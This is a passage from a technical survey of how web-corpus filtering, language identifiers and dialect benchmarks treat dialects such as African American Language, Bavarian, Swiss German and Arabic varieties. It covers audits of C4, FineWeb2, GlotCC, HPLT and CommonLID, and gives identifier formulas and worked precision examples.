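RedPajama-v2 applies little filtering and has the highest share. That figure is uncertain, because its margin of error is ±0.09 percentage points and the document counts published with it imply a share of nearly 0.4%. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational, and its share is about a thirtieth of FineWeb's. Some of that drop reflects subject matter, since song lyrics and casual posts would score low as teaching material in any variety.

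#### How good was the detector?

Deas and colleagues tested the detector on C4. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics judged 1,054 of the texts it picked out.

| Detector's probability | Documents in C4 | Share in which annotators found features of the variety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
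| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The detector performed worst on the text it classified most confidently. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, which are common in tweets by African Americans but are not examples of the dialect's grammar.

Weighting the rows by the number of documents gives an overall hit rate of about 42%. If that rate held for everything the detector picked out, C4's share would fall from 0.07% to about 0.03%. But the table covers only about 60,000 of the 280,604 documents the detector picked out. The rest scored below 0.5, and the annotators read none of them. They also didn't read any documents the detector rejected, so nobody knows how much of the dialect it missed.

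The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the general finding is much more reliable. Even if the detector had found only one in ten of the relevant documents, with no false positives, their share of C4 would still be under 1%.

Some of the text that did contain features of the dialect was a poor sample of it. Annotators thought that 51% of such texts in C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a human. Other texts were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents the detector flagged in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics. Lyrics are genuine writing, but they differ from how people usually talk or would phrase a request to a chatbot.

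### Blocklists and quality filters

C4's builders removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities and other "bad words". Deas and colleagues found that this step cut the whole corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 7.6%, and cut documents labelled African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

The detector's errors affect both counts, so 37% is only an estimate for the dialect itself. Deas and colleagues found supporting evidence when they used another program to look for 17 grammatical features, including double negatives and the missing "is". All of them were less frequent after the blocklist was applied. The missing "is" was the most common before filtering and dropped much further than most, so the blocklist also changed the mix of grammatical features a model would see.

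The blocklist removed many texts that the annotators considered unsuitable for a language model to produce. They still judged 28.9% of the remaining dialect texts inappropriate and 24.5% likely to reinforce stereotypes. Both figures are weak evidence, because the annotators' agreement was slight on appropriateness and no better than chance on stereotypes.

Many newer corpora rely on filters that score each document and keep the ones with high scores. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them:

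- language filters, which estimate whether a text is in English
- toxicity filters, which learn from comments that people have marked as abusive
- quality filters, which compare a text with sources such as Wikipedia and books, or ask a chatbot to rate it

One audit compared texts from RedPajama-v2 that a detector had labelled African American Language with a probability of at least 0.8 and an equal number that it had labelled mainstream white English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language texts lower average scores.

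This evidence of bias is weaker than it looks because it depends on the same detector. In C4, fewer than a third of the documents that the detector scored this high had any recognizable features of the dialect. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, the filters may have been rightly marking down lists of search terms. The mainstream texts were also about 50% longer on average, and length can affect a filter's score. Average scores do not show how many documents a corpus would lose, since that depends on where its builders set the cut-off.

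A second test used text known to come from the intended sources: transcripts of conversations, hip hop lyrics, and tweets that the detector's creators had collected. Most filters scored the conversations highest, which suggests that genre strongly affects the scores. The test had no mainstream conversations, lyrics or tweets for comparison, so it cannot show a penalty for dialect either. Deas and colleagues point out that transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online and that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share more than the filters do.

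Two of the three filters that did not give the dialect group lower scores used Wikipedia as their model of good text. This result goes against the common suspicion that comparing web pages with Wikipedia, as CCNet did, penalizes dialect. A different Wikipedia-based filter could still do so, but being trained on Wikipedia is not enough to prove that it does.

### What carries over from English

The evidence for English is better mainly because the resources for an audit already exist. C4 is available with and without its blocklist, a detector and a catalogue of grammatical features were ready to use, and the team could hire native speakers with relevant training. Few dialects of German or Arabic have all of these resources, and many have none.

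The percentages do not apply to other languages, but some of the mechanisms do. According to Kreutzer and colleagues, mC4, which covers 101 languages, also drops pages containing "bad words". The list for a standard language may include words that are harmless in a dialect, or may reflect what speakers of the standard variety consider rude. How often this happens outside English is unknown.

Language identifiers are also more likely to mislabel or discard Bavarian text than African American Language before quality filtering. Most writers of African American Language use largely the same spelling as other English writers, so an identifier will usually label their text as English, though Deas and colleagues found that it received lower scores. Bavarian spelling differs much more from the standard, which raises the risk of misidentification but also makes the dialect easier for auditors to find.

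Any audit that relies on a dialect detector needs to check the detector's output. A team that used a Bavarian detector to count Bavarian pages in CC-100 could get a precise-looking count in which most matches were false positives, such as place names and football clubs. In C4, three native speakers and about a thousand texts were enough to expose this problem.

### When cleaning affects countries unevenly

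Dunn (2024), in *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora*, examined cleaning from a different angle, by following it country by country. The starting point was a web corpus of 427 billion words, which assigns text to countries mainly by internet domain, such as *.ch* for Switzerland. Dunn then cleaned it in three steps:

1. Keep a document only if two language identifiers agree on its label. This left 332 billion words.
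2. Remove repeated passages, which left 219 billion.
3. Remove outliers, meaning text that is unusually hard or unusually easy to predict. This left 213 billion.

The corpus lost half its words overall, but the losses varied widely.

| Region | Words before (millions) | Words after (millions) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 49,521 | 7,389 | 85% |
| Brazil | 2,265 | 718 | 68% |
| Southern Africa | 42 | 15 | 64% |
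| Oceania | 329 | 134 | 59% |
| Russia | 15,363 | 11,240 | 27% |

Removing duplicates cut Chinese from 6.7% of the corpus to 1.2%. Some regions may lose more text simply because they had more junk, but Dunn argues that this does not explain the loss in East Asia. The drop appeared in many countries at once, while one bad source would have affected only one or two, so the method itself probably affects Chinese differently.

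The third step is the most relevant to dialects. CCNet judged all German pages by a model of German Wikipedia, and Dunn expected this to exclude many pages in under-represented varieties. The alternative was to train a separate model for each pair of language and country with at least 5 million words, so that German from Switzerland is compared only with other German from Switzerland. Each document gets a log probability x from its model, and then a score:

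M = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

MAD is the median distance of the documents from their median. Like a standard deviation, it measures spread, but a few extreme documents hardly affect it. Dunn removed documents with M above 3 or below −3. If a country's median is −50 and its MAD is 4, a document at −60 has an M of about −1.7 and is kept, while one at −70 has an M of about −3.4 and is removed.

This step removed only 2.9% of the text and barely changed the balance between countries. Dunn did not run the Wikipedia version on the same corpus, so it is not clear how much dialect the local models saved. The local models could also still remove a page in Swiss German dialect as an outlier, because most German text on Swiss websites is in the standard language.

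To see whether cleaning had improved the corpus, Dunn measured how closely each part resembled reference text in the right language, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, the Bible and film subtitles, and how closely it resembled tweets from the right country. Most parts resembled both more closely after cleaning.

German from Switzerland moved closer to the reference German at each step. Dunn counts this as an improvement, which it is for removing junk. For dialect the result is ambiguous, because deleting every Swiss German sentence would also make the corpus more like ordinary German. The choice of reference also matters. Outside France, cleaning made French text more like local tweets but slightly less like the reference French, and Dunn concludes that the reference collection does not represent those varieties well. The tweets are not a neutral standard either, because Dunn sorted them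 with the same language identifiers, which may already have removed some dialect.

### Balancing a corpus by country

One response to these imbalances is to choose how much text each country contributes. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, estimated how many internet users each language has in each country:

users of a language = population × share of people online × the language's share of the country's web text

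Each country's target is its share of the language's users worldwide. A program repeatedly removes 1,000 words from the country furthest above its target until the corpus reaches the planned size. Any country that started with at least a million words keeps at least a million.

Spain dominated the original Spanish data but supplies only 9.3% of the balanced corpus. Dunn and Adams also compared word frequencies in the new corpora with those in an unbalanced corpus from 2017. The correlation was 0.71 for English from countries such as the United States and Britain but 0.61 for English from countries such as India and Nigeria, so the older corpus represented the second group less well.

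The corpus Dunn and Adams built is not very close to the population balance they aimed for. Ireland contributes 510 million words of English and the United States 500 million, although the United States has more than sixty times as many people. Cuba contributes slightly more Spanish than Mexico. Dunn and Adams explain that some countries have too little text to reach their targets, but the United States and Mexico both had plenty of unused text. The totals look more like an even split among the larger contributors, which may still be useful to someone who wants a range of national varieties.

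Country is also a rough proxy for dialect. The German corpus has about 200 million words each from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but these counts are weak evidence of how much of the text is Bavarian or Alemannic, because balancing a corpus by country can add more Austrian news without adding more dialect.

### Corpora with a thousand labels

Another response is to give more varieties their own labels. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2*, a corpus covering over 1,000 languages, from nearly 100 Common Crawl snapshots. They identified languages with GlotLID, which has far more labels than the 176 in fastText. Each label combines a language code with a script, so Standard Arabic has different labels in Arabic and Latin script.

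Penedo and colleagues also dropped the single cut-off of 0.5 for all languages. They set a separate threshold for each label, based on the median and standard deviation σ of its scores:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − σ))

Suppose the scores for Alemannic had a median of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The threshold would be 0.45, so a page scoring 0.48 would be kept, though it would have failed the old rule. If German had a median of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the formula would give 0.93, which the upper limit reduces to 0.9. A page whose best label was German at 0.6 would then be discarded, though it would have passed the old rule. The change is therefore likely to keep more of the dialect pages that the identifier labels as dialect, but discard more of those it labels as the standard language with only moderate confidence.

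Penedo and colleagues chose the formula by training models in nine languages and testing them on benchmark tasks. For Arabic, thresholds above 0.8 worked best. The nine languages included no dialects in the sense used here, so the tests could not show whether a strict threshold harms text that mixes Standard and Egyptian Arabic.

Penedo and colleagues ran GlotLID only on the pages left after fastText had removed those it classified as English with a score of at least 0.65. If fastText removes a page in an English-based creole at this step, GlotLID, the better identifier, cannot correct the error because it never processes the page.

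*GlotCC* used the same identifier on newer web pages and obtained text under 1,275 labels. It then audited up to 20 pages in each of 653 languages. On average, 93% of the pages were in the right language, and the median language had no errors. These results are much better than those of the 2021 audit, in which small languages did especially badly, but the two audits covered different languages and used different methods.

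The figure of 93% is probably too high. The corpus's makers checked their own work, and mostly did not know the languages. They looked for clues such as a language code in the web address, a flag, or a contact address, and left out languages they could not determine. These clues can separate Finnish from Estonian, but a Bavarian blog may well have a German address and a "German" tag. The samples were also small. Even if all 20 pages in a sample are correct, the true error rate could be as high as 14%. Half the labels had only 14 documents or fewer to sample from.

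A corpus can also avoid some errors by merging labels. GlotCC combines Iranian Persian with Dari, the variety spoken in Afghanistan, which eliminates labeling errors between the two. Oepen and colleagues kept the two labels separate and gave their identifier more training text for Dari. Merging improves the accuracy figures, but developers then cannot select or count the Dari text.

Having more labels can even work against dialects when a filter checks for consistency. GlotCC's software catches junk by labelling each line as well as the whole page, and removing the page if at least 60% of the line labels differ from the page's label. But it might label the lines of a Swiss German post in an unusual spelling variously as Alemannic, German, Bavarian and Luxembourgish. The post could then look like noise, whereas it would look consistent and stay in if German were the only available label. GlotCC's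 makers acknowledge that their filters favour text in a single language over mixed text. HPLT 3.0 uses a softer check, giving each document a quality score that depends partly on whether its segments match the document's language, and developers can choose which scores to accept.

Many of the smallest collections cover a narrow range of subjects. In GlotCC, religious websites supply about 44% of the documents for languages with fewer than 100 documents. In HPLT 3.0, biblical pages make up more than half of the documents in up to 25 languages. Such a collection can be entirely in the right language but contain little everyday vocabulary, such as the words in a request to set an alarm.

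### From the text to the model

An audit describes a model's training data, but linking that data to the model's behaviour requires separate evidence. Kreutzer and colleagues looked for such a link by comparing the quality of training text in 21 languages with the scores of a translation model trained on similar data. The scores had a correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct text, 0.66 with the amount of text, and 0.73 with the product of the two, which is roughly the amount of correct text. These results are consistent with correct text improving translation, but the sample is small, and languages with more correct text tend to have other advantages, such as a closer relationship to English.

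Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the kind of text matters. They trained XLM-R on two sets of Mongolian text in the traditional script, each about 900 MB. One set was authentic, and the other was converted from Cyrillic by a program that makes frequent mistakes. The model trained on authentic text steadily improved at predicting new authentic text, while the model trained on converted text became much worse at this. An audit that recorded only language, script and size would not have distinguished the two sets.

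Better labels do not guarantee a better model either. Penedo and colleagues trained separate models on pages selected by fastText and by GlotLID. The models trained on GlotLID's pages did better in the languages with more text but slightly worse in those with less. They chose GlotLID anyway for its wider coverage. The GlotCC team trained no models because most of the corpus's languages have no test data.

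A model can also handle a variety that is almost absent from its training data if it has learned a closely related one, as the tests on Bavarian requests showed. A count of Bavarian pages could not have predicted how well the models would do or how much they would improve with more such pages.

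## Tests of software that identifies languages and dialects

Every later step in building a corpus depends on the language labels that software gives to web pages. Developers usually test this software on clean sentences, where the best programs score above 90%. Scores are lower on ordinary web text, and often lower still when two varieties are closely related.

### How a character n-gram identifier works

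CCNet, FineWeb2 and HPLT 3.0 all used identifiers built with fastText, a free text-classification program that breaks text into words and character n-grams, which are runs of consecutive characters. For example, the Bavarian *ozumruafa* contains the three-character runs *rua*, *uaf* and *afa*, while Standard German *anzurufen* contains *ruf*, *ufe* and *fen*. The GlotLID identifier, which FineWeb2 later adopted, used runs of two to five characters (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023).

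In training, fastText learns a vector **v** for each n-gram and a vector **w** for each language. To label a text with n such pieces, it averages their contributions to each language's score s, then turns the scores into probabilities:

sₗ = (1/n) × Σ_g **w**ₗ · **v**_g

pₗ = exp(sₗ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Each n-gram contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, so a single decisive clue has little effect on the result for a long text. In the Bavarian request about Stephanie, half of the 38 letters are in words that Standard German spells the same way (*Stephanie*, *am* and *Dienstag*). Suppose each n-gram from these words scores 1 point higher for German, and each of the others scores 4 points higher for Bavarian. If each group supplies half of the n-grams, Bavarian leads by 1.5 on average, which gives it a probability of 82% against German. In a longer message where only one n-gram in five is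 distinctively Bavarian, the average lead falls to zero and the two labels are equally likely.

Human readers can often tell similar languages apart by a single clue, such as the word for milk, which is usually *mleko* in standard Serbian and *mlijeko* in Bosnian and Croatian. But *OpenLID-v3* reports that identifiers often confused Bosnian with Serbian even when such spellings were present, apparently because the two languages shared so many other words. Very colloquial passages, with run-on sentences and little punctuation, were the most likely to be labelled "not a language". Those passages came from parliamentary debates, and dialect posts on social media are likely to be even more colloquial.

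Averaging also means that one repeated word can decide the result. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) collected web text that software had labeled as Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. Half of the sentences were English and contained the word "essay" at least three times. The software mislabeled them because the letters *essa* are common in Oromo.

### Small error rates and rare dialects

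Caswell and colleagues also explained why an identifier can do well in tests and still produce an unusable corpus. Let x be the share of web pages in the target language, r the identifier's recall, and f its false positive rate, which is the share of all other pages that wrongly get the label. Then:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

Test sets often contain equal amounts of each language. If an identifier finds all 1,000 Alemannic pages in such a set and mislabels one of 1,000 German pages as Alemannic, its precision for Alemannic is 99.9%. The web is far less balanced. The table applies the formula to the February 2019 counts from Wenzek and colleagues, treating 105.4 million German and 7,615 Alemannic pages as the true numbers and assuming the identifier finds every Alemannic page.

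| German pages mislabelled as Alemannic | False Alemannic pages | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 105,400 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,540 | 42% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,054 | 88% |

The problem is smaller for Egyptian Arabic. With 44,384 Egyptian pages against 7.13 million Arabic ones, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a precision of 86%. The real error rate could easily be higher because the two varieties share a script and much of their vocabulary.

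The fastText identifier that Wenzek and colleagues used labelled only 7,615 pages as Alemannic, so it cannot have made errors at the rate in the first row. Even if all of those pages had been German, the rate would have been about 1 in 14,000. The identifier's developers did not give small languages extra weight in training, and Caswell and colleagues expect such an identifier to make fewer false matches but miss more genuine text. OSCAR, which used the same software, contained four sentences labelled Bavarian after deduplication, and only one of them was Bavarian.

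Caswell and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained their identifier on equal amounts of text in each language. They ran it on about 100 billion web documents, then asked fluent speakers, or speakers of a closely related language, to judge samples of the results. Only 2% of the "Swiss German" sentences were in Swiss German. They tried three filters:

- Keeping sentences in which at least 20% of the words were on a Swiss German word list left the figure at 2%.
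- Keeping sentences with at least one word typical of Swiss German and rare elsewhere on the web also left it at 2%.
- A larger neural network, trained partly on the noisy web text itself, raised it to 16% and removed 88.5% of the data.

Swiss German was an especially hard case for the neural network, which raised the median share of correct sentences across 17 languages from 5.5% to 71.2%. Caswell and colleagues attribute the difficulty to German, which is similar and far more common online, and to other related languages that had no label in their identifier.

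### GlotLID's coverage and training data

Adding labels is one way to deal with related languages that a classifier doesn't cover. Kargaran and colleagues trained GlotLID on 289 million sentences in 1,832 languages, and later versions have more than 2,000 labels. Most of the text came from Wikipedia, news sites, storybooks, religious texts and collections of translations. They generally avoided web crawls because the language labels in crawled text are unreliable.

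The extra labels can also improve results for large languages. On translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, GlotLID had an F1 of 0.85 for English, compared with 0.43 for OpenLID, which covered about 200 languages. OpenLID had probably labeled many texts as English that were in languages it did not cover.

Kargaran and colleagues also suggest adding up the probabilities of related varieties. CCNet's rule can discard a Swiss German page because its score is split between German and Alemannic. Adding the two probabilities could keep the page, but someone would still have to decide which variety it was in.

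For many of the smallest languages, the Bible and similar works are the only training text available, so an identifier trained on them might well miss a chat message about setting an alarm. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Penedo and colleagues that GlotLID tends to select religious pages when it sorts web text. This may partly explain why so much of the text in GlotCC's smallest collections comes from religious sites, but churches and missionaries also publish in many languages that have little else online.

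### CommonLID's test on web text

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID to test identifiers on ordinary web text. More than 80 contributors, mostly from the language technology community, read pages in languages they knew and highlighted the parts in each language. After cleaning, the dataset had 373,230 labelled lines in 109 varieties.

The table compares eight identifiers on CommonLID and on FLORES+, a set of professionally translated sentences from Wikimedia sites. Scores are macro F1 as percentages. The "FLORES+" and "CommonLID" columns count only varieties that the identifier has a label for. In the last column, a variety without a label scores zero.

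| Identifier | CommonLID varieties with a label | FLORES+ | CommonLID | CommonLID, all 109 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 87.8 | 79.3 | 49.5 |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 74 | 92.2 | 72.6 | 49.3 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 96.5 | 68.6 | 60.4 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 90.4 | 68.0 | 47.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 71.5 | 66.2 | 34.3 |
| Franc | 70 | 80.4 | 61.3 | 39.3 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 86.2 | 57.8 | 46.4 |
| AfroLID | 23 | 67.9 | 43.5 | 9.2 |

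All eight identifiers scored lower on web text, though some of the drop could be because the two test sets cover different languages. CLD2, which was trained on web pages, lost only 8.5 points, while GlotLID lost 27.9. This fits the idea that identifiers do best on the kind of text they were trained on, but CLD2 also covers fewer small languages, so it had an easier set to label. GlotLID came first on the full list of 109 languages because it has labels for many more of them.

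For a more even comparison, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues combined CommonLID with five other test sets and kept only the 76 languages that every identifier except AfroLID covers. GlotLID scored 91.6 and CLD2 84.7. On a smaller sample of the same material, GlotLID scored 93.5 and the chatbot model GPT-5 91.8. When the test covered 1,351 languages, GlotLID scored 90.0 and GPT-5 70.3. GlotLID had an advantage here because much of the test material for small languages was Bible text, which was also in its training data. Chatbots newer than GPT-5 may do better.

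The averages are less reliable than they look because they give every variety equal weight, and 31 of the 109 have fewer than 100 lines. The single line of Polish counts as much as the 43,189 lines of Uzbek. CommonLID also contains little dialect text. It has 1,102 lines of Egyptian Arabic, 226 of Moroccan and 15 of Tunisian, but none of Bavarian, Low German or Alemannic, so it cannot be used to measure how often identifiers mislabel these three as German.

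A bigger limitation is that Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing identifiers (fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID) to select the pages. They also added text from MADLAD-400, a corpus already sorted with another identifier. If all of these tools label a Moroccan Arabic post as Standard Arabic, someone who asks for Moroccan pages will never see it. The test therefore probably overestimates how much dialect text the identifiers find, and it may favour the tools used to select the pages. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge the problem but considered it unrealistic to have people search random web pages for a rare language.

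### Separate tests for close relatives

An average score over 200 languages can hide serious confusion within a small group. *OpenLID-v3* therefore tests several groups of related languages separately. The paper presents an update of OpenLID-v2, the identifier used for HPLT 3.0. The new version has labels for 194 languages and one for text that is not in any language. OpenLID-v2 had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic but not in Latin letters, which is why a lot of Serbian text ended up in HPLT's Bosnian files.

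The table gives precision and recall as percentages.

| Test text | OpenLID-v3 precision | OpenLID-v3 recall | GlotLID precision | GlotLID recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nynorsk, FLORES+ | 98.4 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 97.5 |
| Nynorsk, SLIDE (a test for Scandinavian languages) | 89.7 | 84.6 | 96.6 | 81.3 |
| Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian | 96.5 | 74.2 | 97.6 | 75.2 |
| Croatian, parliament | 87.5 | 79.2 | 81.0 | 90.5 |
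| Serbian in Latin letters, parliament | 95.0 | 53.8 | 97.1 | 31.6 |
| Bosnian, parliament | 11.6 | 47.7 | 9.6 | 43.8 |

OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID both have nearly perfect scores for Nynorsk on FLORES+, but on SLIDE they miss about 15% and 19% of Nynorsk texts, respectively. The Bosnian row is a small example of the base-rate problem. The test had only 153 Bosnian texts and 2,447 Croatian or Serbian ones, and OpenLID-v3 labelled more than a fifth of the Croatian and Serbian texts as Bosnian. Some of these errors are debatable, because the correct label for each text was based on the country of the parliament it came from. In a manual check, about 20% of the mislabelled texts had no clear sign of which language they were in.

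Test labels can also be wrong. OpenLID-v2 seemed to mistake 31% of the Occitan samples in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for Ligurian, but the Occitan section included four translations in Francoprovençal, a separate language for which OpenLID-v2 had no label.

Accepting a label only when two identifiers agree can improve precision. For the three languages of Italy, requiring agreement between OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID raised precision to 98.5%, but it lowered recall to 69.0% and removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On text from Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users, the two identifiers never agreed, so the rule would have discarded all of it. The developers still chose this method for the next corpus, HPLT 4.0, because it produced the fewest false positives overall.

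They also merged eight Arabic dialects into a single Arabic label because the identifier confused them too often. A different kind of software is designed to separate those dialects.

### Dialect identification competitions

Dialect identification is harder than most language identification because the varieties are all closely related. Researchers often compare methods in shared tasks, competitions where every team submits predictions for the same test set. VarDial, a workshop on similar languages and dialects, has organized such tasks since at least 2014. The texts in Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian above come from its 2022 task on the languages and dialects of Italy. Another series of shared tasks, NADI, has covered Arabic dialects since 2020.

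The early NADI tasks used tweets, with the author's location as the label. In 2022 the best systems had a macro F1 of 36.5% on one test set and 19.0% on another. Location is a poor guide to dialect in some countries. In *NADI 2024*, Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues (2024) asked speakers to check 75 dialect tweets from each of several countries. The speakers accepted 71 of the tweets from Egypt as possible Egyptian Arabic, but only 37 of those from Tunisia as possible Tunisian.

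Place names cause another problem. In the 2021 data, 52 of the 66 tweets that mentioned Lebanon had the label "Lebanon". A classifier can do well on such data by learning country names, which would not help it recognize a Lebanese speaker talking about Egypt.

NADI switched to speech in 2025. The winning entry, described in *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025), identified the dialect of 79.8% of the recordings. Recordings preserve differences in pronunciation that Arabic spelling often hides, so this result does not show that text classifiers had improved.

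The 2026 task tested whether such results hold for new recordings. In *NADI 2026*, Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues (2026) collected speech from 18 cities in six countries and told the teams only that the countries were among 20 possibilities. The organizers' baseline system was 81.2% accurate on recordings like those it was trained on, but 28.7% accurate on the new ones. The best team reached 56.2%. An accuracy figure for Arabic dialects therefore means little unless the reader knows where the recordings came from.

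### Sentences that are valid in several dialects

A test's design can also cause low scores. Keleg and Magdy (2023), in *Arabic Dialect Identification under Scrutiny*, object that most tests accept only one dialect for each sentence. In a collection of parallel translations, "Where is the station?" was translated identically into the dialects of 12 countries. If the test label is "Syria" and a classifier answers "Jordan", the answer counts as wrong even though a Jordanian could have written the sentence.

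Suppose that a sentence is valid in n dialects and that its label is a random choice among them. Even a perfect classifier can then match the label only one time in n. If Pₙ is the percentage of sentences valid in exactly n of N dialects, the highest accuracy it can expect is:

P₁ + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + … + P_N/N

If 40% of the sentences are valid in two dialects and the rest in one, the limit is 60 + 20 = 80%.

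Keleg and Magdy then checked how many of a classifier's apparent errors were real. They trained the classifier on tweets from 18 countries and tested it on a separate set, where its accuracy was 50.7%. Native speakers of seven dialects reviewed 490 sentences that the classifier had assigned to their dialect but that had a different label in the test set. They accepted 325 of the sentences (66%) as valid in their dialect. Counting those answers as correct raised the macro F1 for the seven dialects from 0.56 to 0.72.

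The figure of 66% may be somewhat high. Only one speaker judged each dialect, and Keleg and Magdy cite earlier findings that people tend to claim too many sentences for their own dialect. The speakers also checked only the classifier's errors, so the correction could only raise the score. If the classifier correctly labelled a sentence as Egyptian but the sentence was also valid in Sudan, the missing Sudanese label did not lower the score.

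A multi-label test counts both the valid labels a system misses and the invalid ones it assigns. For NADI 2024, Abdul-Mageed and colleagues showed 1,120 tweets to three speakers from each country and asked whether someone who spoke one of their country's dialects could have written each tweet. In the development set, 84 of the 120 tweets (70%) were valid in at least two of eight countries. The true overlap could be smaller, because a tweet needed only one "yes" and one "maybe" from a country's three speakers to count as valid there.

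The table shows how different strategies performed on the test set. The figures are macro averages, in per cent.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team | 46.5 | 57.1 | 50.6 |
| Baseline: the likeliest dialects, up to 90% total probability | 60.7 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Random yes or no for each dialect | 30.4 | 50.2 | 37.2 |
| Baseline: only the likeliest dialect | 76.8 | 17.8 | 27.3 |

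The baseline that gave only one dialect was usually right, with a precision of 76.8%. This supports Keleg and Magdy's view that single-label tests understate how often a classifier's answer is acceptable. But the baseline found fewer than a fifth of the valid labels, and its F1 was lower than that of random guessing. The best team was only 13 points above random. Identifying every dialect in which a sentence is valid therefore remains difficult, even when the test gives credit for each one.

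Keleg, Goldwater and Magdy (2025), in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, added speakers from Jordan and Saudi Arabia and analysed 978 of the dialect tweets. They grouped 11 countries into five regions, which should be easier to tell apart than countries, but 56% of the tweets were valid in more than one region, and 116 were valid in all five. Under Keleg and Magdy's formula, a perfect classifier would reach an accuracy of only 58% to 69% on a single-label test of these tweets.

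Longer tweets tended to be valid in fewer countries, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). The correlation between the number of countries and how far a tweet departed from Standard Arabic was stronger (−0.52). A short tweet full of local words may fit only one country, even though a longer one can be valid almost everywhere if its language is nearly standard.

Texts in languages other than Arabic can also be valid in more than one variety. A Norwegian speaker rechecked a set of Nynorsk samples for *OpenLID-v3* and found that 40% were also valid in Bokmål, the other written standard. But even when several answers were accepted, OpenLID-v3 gave an acceptable label in only 46% of cases on the posts of 123 Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian Twitter users.

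CommonLID's annotators had similar difficulties. More than one person labelled 67,625 of the lines, and their labels differed on 2,137 of these. On 1,218 of the disputed lines, both labels were kinds of Arabic. The labels on 746 of those were "Arabic" and "Modern Standard Arabic", which can both be correct, so these were not disagreements about dialect. Another 283 had the labels "Modern Standard Arabic" and "Egyptian Arabic", which is closer to the problem that Keleg and Magdy describe.

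### How a misidentified variety stays out of the next corpus

Errors in one corpus can carry over to the next. If developers have little labelled text in a dialect, their identifier will probably label many dialect pages as the standard language, or score them so low that the corpus software discards them. The next team then finds few pages labelled as the dialect, and has little text for training or testing a better identifier.

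Some of CommonLID's contributors experienced part of this cycle when they ran out of pages to annotate at the project's events, because existing identifiers had found so few in their languages. The evidence for the cycle comes from separate cases like this one, since none of these studies follows a single dialect from one corpus to the next.

People can break the cycle by supplying the labels. Caswell and colleagues asked native speakers to write sentences for training data, and Wikipedia editions in dialects are already labeled. Such text may still differ from what people write elsewhere online.

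Carefully reading a finished corpus can also help. After inspectors found Serbian in Latin letters in HPLT 3.0's Bosnian files, the developers added the missing label. Recall rose from zero to 50% on 110 Serbian samples that the old identifier had mislabelled. But recall on the same samples drops to 3.6% if the identifier also has to agree with GlotLID, as in the method for HPLT 4.0. These samples were unusually hard, so the new corpus should capture a much larger share of Serbian text overall.

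The same update removed the separate label for Egyptian Arabic. Egyptian pages can still enter a corpus under the merged Arabic label but, as with Dari in GlotCC, developers who rely on that label cannot pick them out to train a new identifier.

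## Benchmarks that compare models on standard and dialect text

A dialect benchmark scores a model on standard text and comparable dialect text to measure the dialect gap. Researchers train or prompt the model for the standard variety, then change only the test text.

Making the standard and dialect texts comparable is difficult. If the dialect texts are shorter, cover other subjects or have a longer list of possible labels, a drop in accuracy on them also reflects those differences. The safest design pairs each standard sentence with a dialect version that has the same meaning and correct label. Blaschke and colleagues, for example, used 361 German requests and their Bavarian translations.

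### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest measure is the German score minus the Bavarian score, which was 33.4 percentage points for the text models in that test. Dividing the Bavarian score by the German one gives a ratio of 0.64, so the models kept 64% of their German score. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio because the size of a difference depends on how well the model did on the standard variety.

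Paired sentences also let researchers see which of a model's answers change between the two versions, and in which direction. Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, reported the harmful-flip rate, the percentage of pairs that a model gets right in the standard variety but wrong in the dialect. Counting how often the two answers agree would also penalize a model for getting the standard version wrong and the dialect version right.

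The table shows invented results for three models on 100 pairs.

| Model | Correct in standard | Correct in dialect | Difference | Ratio | Harmful flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0.89 | 14 |
| B | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0.84 | 12 |
| C | 70 | 61 | 9 | 0.87 | 9 |

Model B has the smallest difference, Model A the highest ratio and Model C the fewest harmful flips. Model A has more harmful flips than its difference suggests because it also got four requests right only in the dialect, and the two kinds of change partly cancel out:

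difference = harmful flips − helpful flips

A developer choosing a model for dialect speakers should look first at the dialect score. Model A gets 80 of the 100 dialect requests right and Model B gets 42, so A is the better choice even though it comes last on two of the three measures of the gap between standard and dialect scores.

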